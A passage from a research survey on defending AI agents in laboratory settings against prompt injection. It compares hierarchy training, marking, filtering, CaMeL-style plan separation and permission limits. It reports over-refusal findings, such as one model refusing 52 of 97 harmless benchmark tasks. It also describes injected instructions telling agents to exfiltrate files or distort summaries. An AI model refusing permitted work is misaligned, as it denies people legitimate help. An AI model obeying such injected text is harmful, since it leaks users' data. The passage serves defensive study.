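Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a program could grade, such as replying in valid JSON or keeping a password secret. An attacker model wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranking instruction, then tested and revised it. GPT-5-Mini answered the final version several times, and the training reinforced the answers that followed the higher-ranking instruction. Some tasks rewarded it for complying with harmless requests that looked forbidden. When trained without those tasks, the model refused too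 much, and its average helpfulness score was 0.613 instead of 0.773.

The training raised the model's score on a fixed OpenAI test of prompt injection from 44% to 100%. In a harder test, 127 people could keep revising their attacks and earned a bonus for succeeding. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when the researchers also had a model check the answers. The training only slightly reduced the model's other abilities. Accuracy on difficult science questions stayed at 83%, while its chat answers beat an older OpenAI model's in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. But the 127 people attacked the same simple kinds of task, not an agent working through a dataset.

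Other researchers have published their methods for openly available models. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the model separate channels for the prompt and the data. An ordinary program marks the boundary with reserved symbols and removes any imitations of those symbols from the data. The model learns to ignore instructions in the data channel by training on examples that contain them. After this training, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, but the strongest automated attack succeeded 58% of the time against a Llama model.

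SecAlign (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's request over answers to the same input that follow an injected instruction. This reduced the success rate of most automated attacks to below 10%, apparently without making the model less useful.

Later tests contradicted the claim about usefulness. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found some loss of usefulness with both StruQ and SecAlign. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found a far larger loss when a SecAlign-trained model worked as an agent. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's personal-assistant tasks before the training and 6.2% after. During training, SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last,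 including the user's.

Their improved method, Meta-SecAlign, varies the position of the injected instruction and uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples. It reduced successful attacks on the same Llama model in AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%, and task completion rose to 84.5%. Completion rose only with this model. With Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, it fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

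Defenses that score well on fixed tests have generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Meta-SecAlign has this weakness.

Ranking by source can also fail when a tool returns a repository's own fields and a submitter's prose in a single message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the original three levels to five, but more levels don't help if text from two sources arrives under one label. Ranking instructions also doesn't help against a false sample description, because it contains no instruction to rank.

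### Marking and filtering untrusted text

A laboratory that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but can change the model's input. One method, Spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a version that puts a random marker before and after every tool output and instructs the model never to follow instructions between the markers. The markers change with each run, so someone who writes a README in advance can't imitate the closing one. The method costs little to run and requires no extra model calls, but it works only if the model follows the instruction to ignore marked commands.

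A filter removes suspicious text before the main model receives it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to do this. It reads the user's request along with the untrusted data, because the same sentence, such as an item on a to-do list, may be an attack in one task and essential information in another. Across three benchmarks, the filter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, while usefulness fell by about 1%. A simpler defense, repeating the user's request after the data, left the rate at 22.8%.

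These results look less impressive when the data contain instructions that the agent needs. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 tasks that require the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. They combined these tasks with attacks to make 560 test cases and tested ten defenses, not including DataFilter. Spotlighting did not protect agents effectively. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, could not reliably distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, and agents using them completed almost no tasks.

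Laboratory protocols pose a similar problem because they consist largely of commands to incubate, wash or centrifuge samples. An agent that reconstructs how a laboratory prepared its samples should report these steps without carrying them out. A defense that makes the model ignore commands could cause the agent to omit steps from its report.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, measured this problem by inserting questions into documents. In one exercise, the model had to list every university in a text, and the inserted question mentioned another university. A model that treated the question as data would add that university to the list, one that obeyed it would answer the question, and one that ignored it would do neither. In 1,168 such cases, none of 48 combinations of model, defense and settings scored well on both security (not obeying the inserted text)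 and fidelity (not leaving it out).

| Model | Did not obey the inserted text | Did not leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| The same model with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |

A model could obey the text and still get credit for including it, so Llama's 96.5% does not mean it usually handled the text correctly. This helps explain an apparently conflicting result for Meta-SecAlign. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite commands without carrying them out, their training raised the success rate from 19.8% to 78.9%.

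Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on how harmful it is to obey a hostile passage compared with losing a harmless one. In their test, SecAlign reduced the share of passages that Llama obeyed by 51.5 percentage points and increased the share it left out by 25.5 points. If only one instruction-like passage in 1,000 is hostile, and obeying the others does no harm, SecAlign would prevent one successful attack for about every 495 harmless passages lost (0.999 × 0.255 ÷ (0.001 × 0.515)). That could be worthwhile for an agent that can send private files, but not for one that only summarizes protocols.

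### Separating the plan from the data

With training, marking and filtering, the same model still reads untrusted text and chooses actions. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models. In his design, a privileged model receives only the user's request and chooses actions, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, builds on this design. Before it sees any of the data, the privileged model writes a short program containing every step of the task. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter sends that text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a value that the privileged model never reads.

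The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may see it (information-flow tracking). Before each tool call, it checks these records against the operator's rules, which might forbid sending private data to an address that came from a downloaded file. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with task performance comparable to an undefended agent's.

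CaMeL checks its rules while the program runs, so a task may fail near the end after hours of work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the rules before the program calls any tool. It turns the program into a map of possible steps and searches for a path that would break a rule. It returns any such path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. A value made from several others inherits the least trusted label among them, so a user's text combined with a stranger's is treated as the stranger's. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

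### One summary under a fixed plan

Suppose a scientist asks an agent to summarize the sample descriptions in the mouse dataset and save the summary in a project folder. Before reading the file, the privileged model writes a plan with three steps:

1. Read the description of each sample.
2. Have the quarantined model summarize the descriptions in 200 words.
3. Save the summary in the project folder.

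If one description also contains an instruction to send the project's files to an outsider, the privileged model never receives it. The quarantined model does, but it has no tool for sending anything, and the interpreter runs only the three steps in the plan. The files are therefore not sent, even if the quarantined model tries to follow the instruction.

If the description contains no request but falsely states that a group of treated mice were untreated controls, the interpreter still runs the same three steps, and the scientist gets a summary that lists the treated mice as controls. The agent followed a safe plan exactly, but nothing in the plan could reveal the error, because the only information about the treatment came from the person who misstated it.

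The plan protects the scientist's files, but an instruction can still corrupt the summary without adding a step. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change the value it returns. For example, the model may leave out some samples if the text contains an instruction to do so.

Tracking the summary's origin helps a little. The system could label the summary as based on a submitter's claims and forbid later steps from using it to select samples without a check. However, the scientist probably wanted the summary to select samples, so someone would still have to check it.

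Similar problems arise when a plan has branches. If the plan specifies one analysis for controls and another for treated animals, a false label can make the program run the wrong one, though it can't add a third.

### The cost of a fixed plan

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss therefore seems to shrink as models improve, though it remains substantial.

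Some of the difficulty arises because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before receiving that output. The researchers therefore added a full description of the output format to every tool. The format is easy to describe for a calendar but harder for repository records, where submitters often make up their own labels. A plan could instead pass each whole record to the quarantined model, but more of the result would then depend on a model that untrusted text can mislead.

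Li and colleagues found severe losses with CaMeL on their tasks, all of which required the agent to change its plan. They argue that these losses were not apparent in earlier benchmarks because few tasks require such changes, only 6 of 97 in AgentDojo. Their main comparison used GPT-4o, an old model, so the losses would probably be smaller with current models. But research also often requires changes of plan, for example when a count table turns out to use unfamiliar gene names. A fixed plan suits routine processing of many similar datasets much better than open-ended exploration.

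CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents. The first retrieved text from a database, and the second, a coordinator, included a summary of that text in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted input from its user, so a stranger's instruction in the database changed its plan. A system like BaseCamp, whose six agents manage a sequencing analysis, would have to guard against this if its developers adopted CaMeL.

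Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL, averaged over five models with 949 attacks each. Most of the improvement came from two older models. Even without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5.

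Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in that benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest it may have associated the test environment with attacks. If so, the benchmark is becoming a poor measure of how useful a defended model would be in ordinary work.

### Limiting the agent's permissions

Operators can also assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and limit what the agent can do. The simplest way is to withhold tools that the task does not require. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Tool Filter, which selects the tools from the user's request before the agent starts work. An agent asked to summarize sample descriptions might receive tools for reading and saving files but none for e-mail. It can't send an e-mail, whatever it reads, but it may get stuck if the task turns out to need a tool that the filter left out.

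Li and colleagues observed this drawback in their tests. Tool Filter severely reduced performance when agents had to change their plans. Progent, which restricts tools with explicit rules, also performed much worse on their tasks because accurate rules were difficult to write for so many tools.

A sandbox can limit the damage from an injected instruction, as it can with parser flaws and HDF5 references. The blocked connection in Kao and colleagues' README study is direct evidence of this, but it comes from a single demonstration involving software installation.

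*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that only some agents have even basic network filtering, such as a list of approved web addresses. It also recommends limits within applications, for instance on which accounts an agent may contact through a messaging service. Such a limit could let a research agent install software from GitHub without letting it upload files there.

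Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to reverse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends both human approval before actions that could do widespread damage and a list of permitted tools for each task. Asking for approval less often should help people pay attention to each request. The request should show the exact command and destination, not just the agent's explanation.

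None of these limits would catch the false summary of the mouse data. Saving a summary is a permitted action, and a person who approves it sees only that the agent wants to write a file to the right folder.

### Can the problem ever be removed?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection may never be fully removed. In an SQL injection, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token from all the text before it.

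StruQ had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. It noted that separating commands from data had solved SQL injection and proposed doing the same for language models. But StruQ's separate channels still feed a single model, and only training keeps that model from obeying the data. The strongest attack's 58% success rate supports David C on this point.

He recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable" and constraining its actions with safeguards outside it. Where the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. He also advises against blocklists of known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly.

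Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, argue that a system can guarantee which actions an agent takes without relying on the model to tell instructions from data. Their argument is a good reply to the NCSC, although they do not address it directly. CaMeL's privileged model can't obey untrusted text because it never receives it. The interpreter provides the guarantee, much as the database provides the protection against SQL injection.

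The two positions are closer than they first appear. David C cites the original CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design, and mentions a later paper by some of the same researchers that describes different architectures for different situations. CaMeL's supporters do not claim that the quarantined model is immune to injection. Separation can prevent unplanned actions, an important consequence of prompt injection, but the model that reads the data remains as easy to confuse as before. This is a major improvement for a laboratory worried about stolen files, but much less useful to one concerned mainly with wrong results.

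David C also endorses a simpler rule from an online discussion, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's dataset would lose access to the laboratory's private files and passwords. According to the news site The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents." A laboratory could keep some of those capabilities by having one agent read public files without credentials and another work with private data. But if the first agent passes its report to the second as ordinary text, the laboratory again faces the problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents.

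### Where the evidence comes from

The table covers defenses for all four routes. "Scientific" means the evidence comes from scientific software, data or research tasks, and "elsewhere only" means it comes from other settings. "Proposal only" means no published test appears to show the defense working against that route.

| Route | Defense | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error | Patching and fuzzing | Scientific | Patches arrive slowly, and fuzzing misses some flaws |
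| Memory error through DNA | Detecting hostile code in reads | Scientific, mostly simulated | Likely false alarms in real laboratories |
| File feature | Strict profiles for opening files | Proposal only | Can reject legitimate datasets |
| File feature | Sandbox without access to secrets | Proposal only | Operators must keep secrets away from the file reader |
| Instruction injection | Training to rank sources | Elsewhere only | Weaker against adversaries who adapt |
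| Instruction injection | Marking untrusted text | Elsewhere only | The model may ignore the markers |
| Instruction injection | Filtering untrusted text | Elsewhere only | Can remove instructions that the task needs |
| Instruction injection | Separating the plan from the data | Elsewhere only | Fewer completed tasks, and summaries can still be wrong |
| Instruction injection | Sandboxes and limits on tools or networks | Elsewhere only | Permitted actions can still do harm |
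| Instruction injection | Human approval | Proposal only | People approve most requests |
| Instruction injection | Reducing privileges to those of the text's author | Proposal only | Greatly limits what an agent can do |
| False metadata | Provenance audit | Scientific, on social questions | Not tested against an adversary who expects it |
| False metadata posing as a trusted field | Strict tracking of where data came from | Elsewhere only | The agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks |
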